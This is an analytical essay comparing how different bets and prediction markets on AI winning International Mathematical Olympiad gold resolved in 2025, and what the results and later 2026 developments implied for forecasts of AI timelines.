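After the July 2025 results, Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold under the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky. Manifold then resolved its market on the bet to Yes, according to a reader's comment under Christiano's original post. On Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, a question about AI winning IMO gold by the end of 2025 resolved to No. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, shows that the last buyers of No paid 99.9 cents for a share worth a dollar if No was right.

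Both groups of traders had their facts right. Their questions sounded alike but had different conditions, as did several others. In 2023, for example, a forecaster bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, $500 that an AI would win gold by 2026. They took most of their conditions from the Metaculus question but dropped its open-source requirement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed to decide the outcome if they couldn't.

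The table compares seven versions. A dash means that the question's main wording sets no condition of its own.

| Question | Proof form | Time limit | Open source | Deadline | Who decides | Outcome and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | Formal or prose | 4.5 hours per paper | Not required | AI built before the 2025 IMO | The two men | Yes, after the July 2025 results |
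| Manifold's market on the bet | As in the bet | As in the bet | Not required | "End of 2025" | Either man | Yes, on Christiano's confirmation |
| Manifold's IMO 2025 market | Formal or prose | Same as for students | Not required | Reported by 20 August 2025 | The market's creator | Conditions met in July 2025 |
| Metaculus's open-source question | – | – | Required | None before 2100 | Metaculus | Still open in October 2025 |
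| Polymarket's 2025 market | – | – | – | 31 December 2025 | Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize | No at 99.9 cents in the last trades |
| The $500 bet with Vassar | – | – | Not required | "By 2026" | The bettors, or Mowshowitz | Conditions apparently met in July 2025 |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean | 4.5 hours per paper | Required before the contest | None | Its committee | Not met in July 2025 |

The answers differed mainly because of the open-source rule, which excluded both OpenAI's and Google's models. Polymarket's own text has no such rule, but Polymarket left the decision to two bodies that do. The Grand Challenge also required Lean, which would have excluded both models anyway. On the Lean forum, Thaman counted two of the challenge's four criteria as unmet, and Eric Wieser didn't think anyone was claiming otherwise. The challenge's name may still have confused people, because Alexander Wei's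 announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), described the result as "a longstanding grand challenge in AI".

Questions without these rules were easy to settle. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that an AI win gold before the end of 2025, and its creator resolved the mathematics option to Yes within days. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which was limited to the 2025 contest, had stricter conditions, but OpenAI's and Google's results met them a month before the deadline. One phrase in its description was imprecise, equating a gold score with roughly the top 50 students. The models shared places 27 to 72 with the students who scored 35, so a trader could have disputed whether they were in the top 50 if the description had not also referred to the gold score itself.

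### The dispute over "by the end of 2025"

The bet behind Manifold's market had been described with two different deadlines. Christiano's summary referred to an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Austin Chen, who created the market, first put "by 2025" in its title. On 25 July 2024, the day Google announced its silver score, he changed this to "by the end of 2025" for clarity. The new title made clear that the 2025 contest counted, but it also suggested that a company would have five months after the contest to produce a winner.

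The argument began in early 2025, just after OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. A trader called AdamK asked on Manifold who was testing it on the 2024 IMO problems. AdamK thought that if it reached gold within the time limit, and OpenAI could confirm that it had not been trained on those problems, Christiano and Yudkowsky might as well settle the bet at once. Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the result wouldn't count because o3-mini was built after the 2024 IMO.

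Neyman described a case in which the larger model, o3, reached gold on the 2024 exam, but no AI built before July 2025 reached it on the 2025 exam. No AI would then have won gold at a contest it predated, and Neyman thought the market should clearly resolve to No. AdamK thought that the model would still have shown the ability the bet was about, and that Metaculus allowed such tests in a question on the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest.

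Metaculus did accept a test of this kind in at least one case. It resolved *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), another question about the IOI, with a date of 3 February 2025. The IOI takes place in summer, so the AI must have qualified on a past contest. But that resolution doesn't carry over to a question with different wording, and Christiano's wording favoured Neyman.

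The practical objection to a later test was contamination. One trader on Manifold pointed out that websites post IMO solutions the day after the exam, along with variants that use the same key idea, so any new model might have trained on them by December. The company could say that it had filtered out the problems, but the trader doubted that anyone could do this reliably. It could also say that it had finished the model before July, but companies train models in many stages, so a model has no obvious completion date. Even if the official data cutoff was in May, later training might have included the problems.

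The market's own rule made this worse, since it would resolve to Yes if either man acknowledged a win. Suppose each had a 20% chance of accepting a contaminated result. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would accept it was 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Austin Chen confirmed on Manifold that he would wait for them to confer but would resolve to Yes even if they still disagreed. Manifold had already cancelled a version of the market with cash prizes, in December 2024, because its criteria weren't good enough for one. (Copies of that version show "resolved Dec 9", which has nothing to do with the gold scores.)

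Other forecasting questions dealt with contamination in different ways. The separate market on the 2025 contest gave companies only a month to report results, which left little time to train on the solutions. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* covers a wider bet, in which a gold counted only if it was clear that the problems weren't in the training data. That condition addresses contamination more directly than a deadline does, but it is much harder to check because outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data.

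### Christiano's terms and his confirmation

Christiano told AdamK and Neyman that he would judge the bet only on the 2025 IMO and expected Yudkowsky to agree. Yudkowsky wrote on Manifold that he and Christiano would probably work out how their debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

Shortly before the contest, Christiano posted his full terms on Manifold. The AI had to be built before 15 July 2025, which meant that by then its software had been written, its computers existed, and someone had chosen the settings for the attempt. Nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. Christiano would assume good faith if the attempt took place within a week of the contest, but less readily after that, because a company with a finished system had no real reason to wait.

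He also wanted to stop companies from trying repeatedly and reporting only the best result. A company couldn't prepare a hundred systems, or run one system a hundred times for four and a half hours each, and then announce the best result. But it could divide one system's computing power among a hundred approaches, provided the system chose which proof to submit. If a hundred different companies each made an attempt, one success would be enough.

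Christiano accepted either prose or formal proofs. People could translate the problems into any formal language, as long as the translation wouldn't help a human contestant and the AI still had to find any answer the problem asked for. There was no partial credit. He expected companies to grade their own results and would accept the grades if they looked defensible. If it was really unclear how graders would have marked the proofs, he would resolve the bet to a probability, assuming that the AI had a good team leader to argue its case.

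His most detailed rules concerned time. If a company reported how long each solved problem took but not how long its system had spent on the others, he would assume that the system had divided its time equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved. For instance, if Problem 4 took almost no time, about two and a quarter hours would remain for each of the other two problems that day, so a two-hour solution to one of them would count but a three-hour solution would not. If a company wouldn't give any times and its system seemed to need a lot of computation, he would assume that the system had exceeded the time limit.

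OpenAI's and Google's results fit these terms easily. Both models worked from the official text within the time limit, and the companies announced the scores within a week of the second paper. Each model produced five complete solutions, so the ban on partial credit made no difference. The dispute over OpenAI's private graders did not matter either, because Christiano had agreed beforehand to accept a company's own marking. The Lean systems would have been harder to judge. ByteDance's Seed-Prover took days on some problems, which ruled it out, and Christiano would have had to ask Harmonic how long Aristotle had worked.

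The results also satisfied Yudkowsky's wording, because a capability that existed in July also existed at the end of the year, so he and Christiano never had to decide whether a late attempt would count. Christiano had said it would be "not crazy" for Yudkowsky to claim victory on a late attempt, though he thought they would then have been predicting different events. He would have raised his forecast only from 8% to 10% if companies had until December to attempt the 2025 exam, but would have given a much higher figure if they could use any past IMO at any time.

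Christiano had made separate forecasts about gold and about the hardest problem. The forecast about gold was wrong, but the other held because no AI solved Problem 6. In *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Mowshowitz writes that the outcome of the bet was not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. That is a fair point about what Christiano believed, but it doesn't make the resolution unclear.

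In the same article, Mowshowitz never doubts that the models reached gold. He was also the adjudicator of the $500 bet, so Vassar would have had little hope of winning on appeal, although neither bettor seems to have announced a formal settlement.

### Why Polymarket's traders expected No

Under the first sentence of Polymarket's rules, the market would resolve to Yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" by 31 December 2025. The rules then name two resolution sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets funds to encourage open AI models for mathematics. The market would resolve to Yes if either source showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Someone who read only the first sentence might have expected the July results to settle the market.

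Neither OpenAI nor Google had won either one. The Grand Challenge, on which Polymarket's answer partly depended, had largely stopped operating and could not declare a winner on looser terms either. Selsam had left, Buzzard opposed dropping the Lean and open-source rules, and Junyan Xu, a member of the Lean forum, described the challenge as "sort of dead".

The IMO gives medals only to students, so a strict reading of "gets a gold medal" leads to No, as do the named sources. A Yes resolution requires the everyday reading, in which a gold-level score counts as a gold medal. A trader could have argued for Yes because the first sentence described the real question and IMO coordinators had confirmed Google's score.

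Struct records about $1 million in volume and 929 traders, so this was not an obscure market. It lists neither a formal ruling nor a challenge to one, so the No has to be inferred from the prices. These left almost no doubt, since some of the last buyers of Yes paid a tenth of a cent for a share that would be worth a dollar if they were right.

Some people had noticed the difference before the contest. In the comments on Manifold's IMO 2025 market, one trader remarked that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money questions were about an open-source AI. At least part of the gap therefore came from the rules rather than from disagreement about AI progress. *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* on Kalshi, another real-money exchange, had a similar problem because it relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets to verify a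 win.

Polymarket used the same rules and the same two sources for its 2026 market, which it opened on 12 November 2025, four months after the gold scores. According to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, Yes was trading at 82 cents in June 2026. In August, Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* showed a price between 15% and 22%, even though AI systems had by then earned perfect scores. Only about $10,000 had been traded, so a few people could have moved the price a long way. Still, such a large fall after a success makes sense only if traders had realised that the success might not count.

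### Public models and the open-source clause

A model available to the public before the contest would have come closer to serving the purpose of the open-source rule. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required only that some people outside the company could run the model and produce the solutions. Its creator, Lovre, resolved it to No on 29 July, citing MathArena's test, in which no public model came near gold.

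A trader objected that Huang and Yang had just obtained five correct solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was public before the contest. Lovre replied that the pair had given the model hints. Lovre also argued that anyone who writes prompts after the solutions are public can steer the model towards them, even unintentionally. In the extreme case, a prompt could contain the solution and ask the model to repeat it. A rule about training data wouldn't prevent this contamination through the prompt.

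Lovre also proposed a way to check the decision. If the same prompting method could get one of the existing models to gold in 2025, and then to gold or close to it on the 2026 problems, Lovre would pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice what they would have won. The offer was unusually good because nobody could have tuned a 2025 prompt to the 2026 exam.

Huang and Yang later succeeded without hints, and their code scored highly on a new university contest. These results weaken Lovre's objection but don't meet the terms of the offer, which required the 2026 IMO. Other traders shared the doubts. The Manifold market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* allowed models to show equivalent performance after the problems came out, but it still stood at 6% in August 2025.

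On 27 November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, the first open-weight model with a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. An open-weight model's developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. *DeepSeek Pushes Open-Source Math AI to Olympiad Heights*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (2025), Willison gives the model's size as 685 billion parameters, a 689-gigabyte download, and notes that its Apache 2 licence lets people reuse and modify it freely.

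DeepSeekMath-V2 came out more than four months too late to meet the Grand Challenge's open-source rule, and it wrote its proofs in prose. It is less clear whether it satisfied Metaculus, which required a score equivalent to gold on the most recent IMO. In November, that was still the 2025 exam. But this requirement does little to prevent contamination, because an exam stays the most recent for a year and its solutions are public for nearly all of that time. DeepSeek's other two headline results don't remove the doubt about contamination, because they were on the 2024 Chinese olympiad and the 2024 Putnam.

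The Metaculus question was still open in October 2025, before DeepSeek's release. The 296 forecasters' combined estimate was 15 August 2026, about a month after the next contest, which suggests that many of them expected an open model to reach gold there.

The 2026 contest produced a good candidate, NVIDIA's officially graded open system, although the system would have missed gold by a point under the Grand Challenge's ban on partial credit. It is unclear whether Metaculus has accepted either this system or DeepSeek's. The forecasters' estimate will have been a few weeks off if Metaculus accepts NVIDIA's result, and nearly nine months too late if it accepts DeepSeek's.

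Some later questions specified what had to be open. Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* allowed either form of proof and required open weights, but the harness (or scaffold) could stay secret. This rule is easy to check, but it gives up much of what the Grand Challenge's openness requirement was meant to achieve. In the AutoFyn tests, changing only the harness raised GLM 5.2 to a gold-level score. A company could therefore meet the terms of such a question with a public model while keeping secret the harness that made gold possible.

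## What the result did to beliefs about AI timelines

Yudkowsky earned his one bit of credit when Christiano confirmed the gold. Christiano had also said that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, or to somewhat less if no AI could solve the hardest problems. No AI solved them. Neither he nor Yudkowsky appears to have said publicly since the contest whether or how the gold changed his timelines.

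### How much of the promised update was left

Anyone who had followed the field should have made part of this update before July 2025. Suppose a reader adopted Christiano's numbers in 2022, so that she would believe 40% after a gold and 23.7% after four contests without one. Until the result is known, her probability of TAI by 2040 should be the average of those two figures, weighted by the current chance of a gold. She could take that chance from Manifold, where the market stood at about 85% around the turn of 2025 and at 45% three days before the contest:

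Turn of 2025: 0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 23.7% ≈ 37.6%

12 July 2025: 0.45 × 40% + 0.55 × 23.7% ≈ 31.0%

The gold would therefore have moved her estimate by nine percentage points in July, compared with fifteen if it had been a complete surprise and about two if it had come at the turn of the year. This assumes that the news behind the market's swings was evidence about TAI only because it changed the chance of a gold. That can't be quite true, since a model like o3 is also direct evidence about TAI.

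Other evidence had also made the 40% figure outdated. When Mowshowitz covered the golds in July 2025, he said many people already put the probability for 2040 far above 40% and gave 40% for dates like 2029.

Christiano's views have since shifted much further than he promised. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. But he said his concerns had grown "especially over the last few weeks", sixteen months after the gold, so the contest can't explain much of the change. Yudkowsky also seems to be focused on other developments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) begins its review of the past year with the rise of coding agents.

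### Those who saw a large update

OpenAI's staff presented the gold as a big step towards general AI. In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Wei measured progress by how long top humans need for a problem. He put this at about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (a benchmark of school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the AIME and 100 for the IMO. Brown said that many people had thought the result was years away and that it had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

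Mowshowitz thought a gold medal alone was surprising but not that big a deal. He was alarmed that general-purpose language models had won it without tools, and took this as a sign of large gains to come in other kinds of reasoning. He also saw no reason for the length of problems that models could solve to stop growing at 100 minutes.

This argument depends on whether OpenAI's method was general, and outsiders had little evidence to judge that. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, pointed out that the new model had scored only slightly more than Google's specialised systems had in 2024, and that people were assuming its method was general.

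A commenter in the *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* thread made the objection more precise, arguing that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry had shown that a system can solve many IMO problems without being generally intelligent. The commenter also argued that proofs are easier to check than OpenAI implied, because a program can in principle translate them into a formal language and verify them. A training method might depend on that property and fail at tasks such as running a real-world project. The July result would look the same whether or not the method was general.

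Another reader replied that Brown had only meant that proofs are much harder to check than numerical answers, which is true. This reader had no strong view on whether the method would carry over. Within weeks, the same model also won gold at the informatics olympiad, according to a comment quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*. That counts against the idea that OpenAI had built a system only for olympiad mathematics, but it doesn't answer the objection about checking, since a computer can test a contest program automatically.

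### Those who had expected it

In the same thread, one commenter called the headline result "not an update for anyone paying attention". The commenter had already bet on a gold when the market was, by their recollection, at about 20%. They expected language models to manage hard proofs that used routine techniques. They thought the timing would depend on laboratories' priorities and developers' skill, so they learned little from the date about the limits of the technology. They did update slightly, because such long proofs might require some ability to pursue a goal over many steps.

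Others objected that the market had been at about 40% just before the announcement, so many people who were paying attention had not expected the result. One of them had been fairly confident that Google DeepMind would win gold first and called the news a large update, but did not yet know which beliefs it should change.

Another reason for calm was that the gold seemed to fit a trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. In *thebayesian's shortform*, the forum user thebayesian was unsurprised by the headline but puzzled that an ordinary reasoning model could win gold. Someone replied by checking the result against METR's trend.

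At a success rate of 80%, o3's time horizon was 20 minutes. OpenAI had released o3 three months earlier, and the reply added six months for the usual delay between building a model and releasing it. It assumed three doublings in those nine months, which gives a time horizon of 20 × 2³, or 160 minutes. IMO contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so the reply concluded that the gold was not much of a surprise.

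The result of this calculation depends mostly on the assumed doubling time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives longer doubling times in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), about 135 days in 2025 and 210 days historically. Another commenter thought the gap between the two models was closer to a year. The table repeats the calculation with these alternatives.

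| Doubling time | Horizon after nine months | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (the reply's assumption) | 160 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 135 days (2025) | 82 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 210 days (historical) | 49 minutes | 67 minutes |

The gold medal looks on trend or overdue in the top row, about on time in the middle row and early in the bottom row. The reply used a faster rate on the grounds that mathematics is easier to check than METR's tasks. That is reasonable, but the rate was chosen after the result was known. A forecaster who had published the same calculation in June would deserve much more credit.

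### Burnham's case for learning little

Greg Burnham's first reaction to OpenAI's announcement was that language models had improved at proofs sooner than he expected. By 7 August, after studying the solutions, he had concluded in his article for Epoch AI that the contest revealed little about AI's mathematical ability. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A contest reveals a new ability if an AI solves a problem that is harder than those AI could already solve, or that demands a different kind of thinking.
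2. The five solved problems were no harder. Deep Think had solved a more difficult problem in May, and even the released Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes solved Problem 3.
3. They did not demand a different kind of thinking either, because the obvious approach works on most of them and the models' proofs contain nothing that earlier models hadn't shown.
4. Problem 6 was far harder than anything an AI had solved, so failing it rules out only extremely rapid progress.
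5. The contest therefore places AI's ability somewhere between medium and "brutal" problems, which is about where it already stood.

Burnham concluded only that this exam gave the new models almost no chance to show new abilities, not that they had none. Nor did the results show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, because this exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50. He would have learned more from a problem like Problem 5 of 2024, which the released version of Deep Think got wrong all six times he tried it.

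The second premise is the most open to challenge. Solving a single hard problem in May shows that a model can sometimes solve such problems, but in July each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. A system that solves problems like these half the time will solve five in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). To have an even chance of solving all five, it needs to succeed about 87% of the time on each.

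Burnham grants this point and calls the gain in reliability a real accomplishment. He found it especially interesting because no program can verify a prose proof, although mathematicians largely agree on what makes one valid. In many other kinds of work, experts also recognise a good result but can't reduce their judgment to a test. If models can learn such standards precisely, the effects would reach far beyond mathematics.

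That concession seems more important for timelines than Burnham's title, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, suggests. An AI that does a job correctly only half the time needs someone to check everything it produces, whereas a reliable one can work alone. His argument is convincing about the hardest problem AI could solve in July 2025, but much less convincing about how soon AI could take over ordinary skilled work.

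### Why surprise is a poor guide

Burnham's numbers before the contest implied roughly an 11% chance that a language model would win gold, so he should have been quite surprised, yet he changed his mind very little. This is consistent, because the size of an update depends on the likelihood ratio, not on how surprising the result is.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Dina and Omar, both put the chance of TAI by 2040 at 25%. Dina gave an AI gold in 2025 an 8% chance, and Omar gave it 80%. A common measure of surprise, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, gives 3.6 bits for Dina and 0.3 bits for Omar.

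Dina thinks a gold depends only on whether a laboratory bothers to try. She gave it an 8% chance whether or not TAI is coming by 2040, so her likelihood ratio is 1 and her probability of TAI by 2040 stays at 25%. She has learned only that she misjudged the laboratories' priorities. If she had kept her overall estimate of 8% but given the gold a 12.8% chance with TAI coming by 2040 and 6.4% without it, as Christiano's promise implies, the gold would have raised her probability of TAI by 2040 to 40%.

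Omar gave a gold medal a 95% chance if TAI is coming by 2040 and a 75% chance if it isn't. Weighted by his 25% probability of TAI by 2040, these average to his overall forecast of 80%. His likelihood ratio is 95/75, or 1.27, so the gold raises his probability of TAI by 2040 from 25% to 30%. He is hardly surprised by the result, but he has learned more about TAI from it than Dina did.

Surprise does matter in one way, because the less surprising a result is, the less it can raise a forecaster's probability. Omar's new probability of TAI is 25% multiplied by the chance he gave to a gold if TAI is coming, divided by the 80% chance he gave to a gold overall. The chance he multiplies by can't exceed 100%, so his new probability can't exceed about 31%. Dina has no such ceiling, so she could update a lot, but she doesn't have to.

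The headline also hides how the AI won. As a commenter in the *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* thread noted, many forecasts had not distinguished between a formal system like AlphaProof and a general language model. Suppose Omar's 80% was really made up of a 70% chance that only a formal system would reach gold and a 10% chance that a language model writing prose would. His numbers might then look like this:

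| What Omar sees | Chance if TAI by 2040 | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | His new probability of TAI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches gold, with no details | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 30% |
| Only a formal system does | 73% | 69% | 1.06 | 26% |
| A language model does | 22% | 6% | 3.67 | 55% |

The headline alone would barely have changed Omar's probability, but learning the method more than doubles it. The size of that increase depends entirely on the 22% and 6% figures. A reader who agreed with Marcus that the model might not be general would put those figures much closer together.

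The date of the gold medal can be evidence in the same way. A forecaster who is certain that an AI will reach gold by 2030 learns nothing from hearing only that one has. But if she gave gold a 40% chance of arriving in 2025 with fast progress and a 20% chance with slow progress, the date alone favors fast progress by a likelihood ratio of 2. The commenter who saw no update held that the date depended on priorities, which amounts to making the two probabilities equal.

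Part of the surprise in July came from the unusually easy exam. An easy exam was equally likely whether AI progress was fast or slow, so that part of the surprise is not evidence for either.

### Timeline forecasts after the gold

No survey seems to have asked the same people about their timelines just before and just after the contest. The best evidence comes from forecasters who publish their own updates. The first of these updates came in August 2025, when Greenblatt wrote on Redwood Research's blog that artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2029 now seemed "substantially less likely". Christiano had promised to update in the opposite direction.

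Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that laboratories would make very fast progress in 2025 by greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. That might have meant a time horizon of eight hours, at a 50% success rate, by August. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month. Progress by this measure was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but the data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to the historical rate. Greenblatt explained in a comment that GPT-5 was mainly the occasion for the post, and that most of his update came from the year as a whole.

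Some reactions to GPT-5 were much stronger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". The comment quoted in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* replied that he was reading too much into OpenAI giving the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model when it had a stronger one in the lab. The complaint seems fair, because most people could judge only the models they could use, and they could not use the one that had won gold.

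Later forecasts come mainly from the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* predicted that coding would be fully automated about three to five years later than its previous model had predicted. By April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had reversed some of that delay for two of the group's forecasters.

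| Published | Forecaster | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ryan Greenblatt | AGI before 2029 less likely |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Coding automation 3 to 5 years later than in its previous model |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Median for coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

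The first two changes do not show that the gold made people expect TAI later. Greenblatt was responding mainly to software tasks, and much of the AI Futures Project's change in December came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. But if the gold made anyone in 2025 expect TAI sooner, other considerations outweighed it in these two forecasts.

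The group also checked its *AI 2027* scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. Both track AI's effect on paid work much more directly than an exam score does.

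### The update of November 2026

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

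Their biggest single source was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark score, gaining about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI's own contribution to the research. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which implies a 1.72-fold speed-up from AI, close to the 1.7-fold figure from Lifland and colleagues.

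They then applied Bayes' rule by keeping only those of their model's simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about that much in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This evidence bears on timelines much more directly than an olympiad does. If AI is already speeding up AI research, better AI should arrive sooner, whereas a gold medal is relevant to the date only through a long chain of assumptions about what olympiad problems require. Lifland and colleagues had also published a model beforehand, and even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

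It is harder to check, however, because the public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence that growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration. The 80% is openly a guess, and under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the low end, AI's share would be only about 8%. The score also comes mostly from tests with clear goals and checkable results, so, like success on proofs, it may not carry over to messier work. And a result so unlikely under a model is evidence against the model as well as for an early date. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this by discussing where their model might have gone wrong.

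Mowshowitz thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also suspected that many of the recent changes were people "fixing their failure to update previously", since the laboratories had been describing their faster progress for months. It is hard to tell whether forecasters also reacted too little to the gold in July 2025, because very few besides Christiano had written down what a gold would mean for their timelines.

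## 2026: perfect scores and the step to research mathematics

In July 2025, several people said what the gold would mean for mathematical research, and their statements could be checked against events within sixteen months. AI systems scored full marks at the next olympiad and then helped to settle two of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

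### Full marks in Shanghai

Two days after the closing ceremony in July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores of 42 out of 42. Huawei used Celia, and Xiaohongshu used dots-note-3.0, which Richard Chen describes as the lightest model in a family of three. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report. In 2025, the best AI systems had shared 27th place.

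Students found the exam hard. The median score was 16, and at least half of the students scored zero on Problem 3 or on Problem 6, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). The United States finished second among the teams, but the International Mathematical Olympiad (2026) results show that only two of its six students solved Problem 3 completely.

The table shows who marked each score except Huawei's, for which AFP names no marker. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran its own test of eight models.

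| Entrant | Score | Marked by |
|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Not named |
| NVIDIA's open system | 30 | Official IMO graders |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline's AI graders |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | Cline's AI graders |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | Cline's AI graders |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline's AI graders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | Cline's AI graders |
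| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | Cline's AI graders |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | Cline's AI graders |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | Cline's AI graders |
| Median student | 16 | IMO coordinators |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, cost 12 cents to run, the figure in Cline's title, compared with about $17 for Claude Fable 5. It scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. But Cline made several attempts at each problem and kept the best mark, and the 12 cents excludes the other attempts. Two AI models, with a third settling disagreements, awarded nine of the 30 points as partial credit on Problems 2, 3 and 6. AI graders had given NVIDIA's system about two points more than the official graders did. An overestimate of that size would put DeepSeek's model one point short of gold.

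Results also differ between the private tests. Kimi K3 scored 35 in Cline's test and 42 in Deedy Das's. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks for Problem 3 from Cline's graders but never solved it in the AutoFyn tests. Different settings or lenient marking could explain both gaps. Lenient marking is less of a worry for Axiom Math's prover, which also got a perfect score in Das's test, because it writes its proofs in Lean.

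Once several systems score 42, the exam can't show which is best or how hard a problem each can solve. At an OpenAI forum event after the 2025 golds, speakers had already said that they had "run out of these human-written benchmarks" and that the real ambition was to push the frontier of science.

### What people expected of a gold in 2025

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, made the boldest dated forecast. He took the golds as a sign that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open problems at the frontier of research, the South China Morning Post reported.

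Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "pure fantasy" in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They wrote that AI had proved only one theorem of even middling importance by itself, in 1996. They argued that olympiad skills are far from the most important ones in research, since many top contestants became competent but not stellar mathematicians, and many top mathematicians never did well in contests. They also cited Kevin Buzzard, who thought it far from certain that solving IMO problems would lead to progress in research.

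Jacob Tsimerman, who won IMO gold in 2003 and a Fields Medal in 2026, sees more overlap between contests and research. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that contests taught him to spend hours on one problem while almost certainly stuck, and "If that's not research math, I don't know what is." His point is about persistence, though, and in 2025 nobody knew how long an AI could keep making useful progress on a problem.

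In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered, "Obviously not." Good research takes months or years, he wrote, far longer than an olympiad problem. He expected AI to face the same obstacles in research as in many jobs, such as handling long context, planning far ahead, staying consistent and learning when the rewards are unclear. But he said researchers might overcome some or all of these soon, or might already have done so. He was judging the evidence as of July 2025 and did not estimate how long a proof would take.

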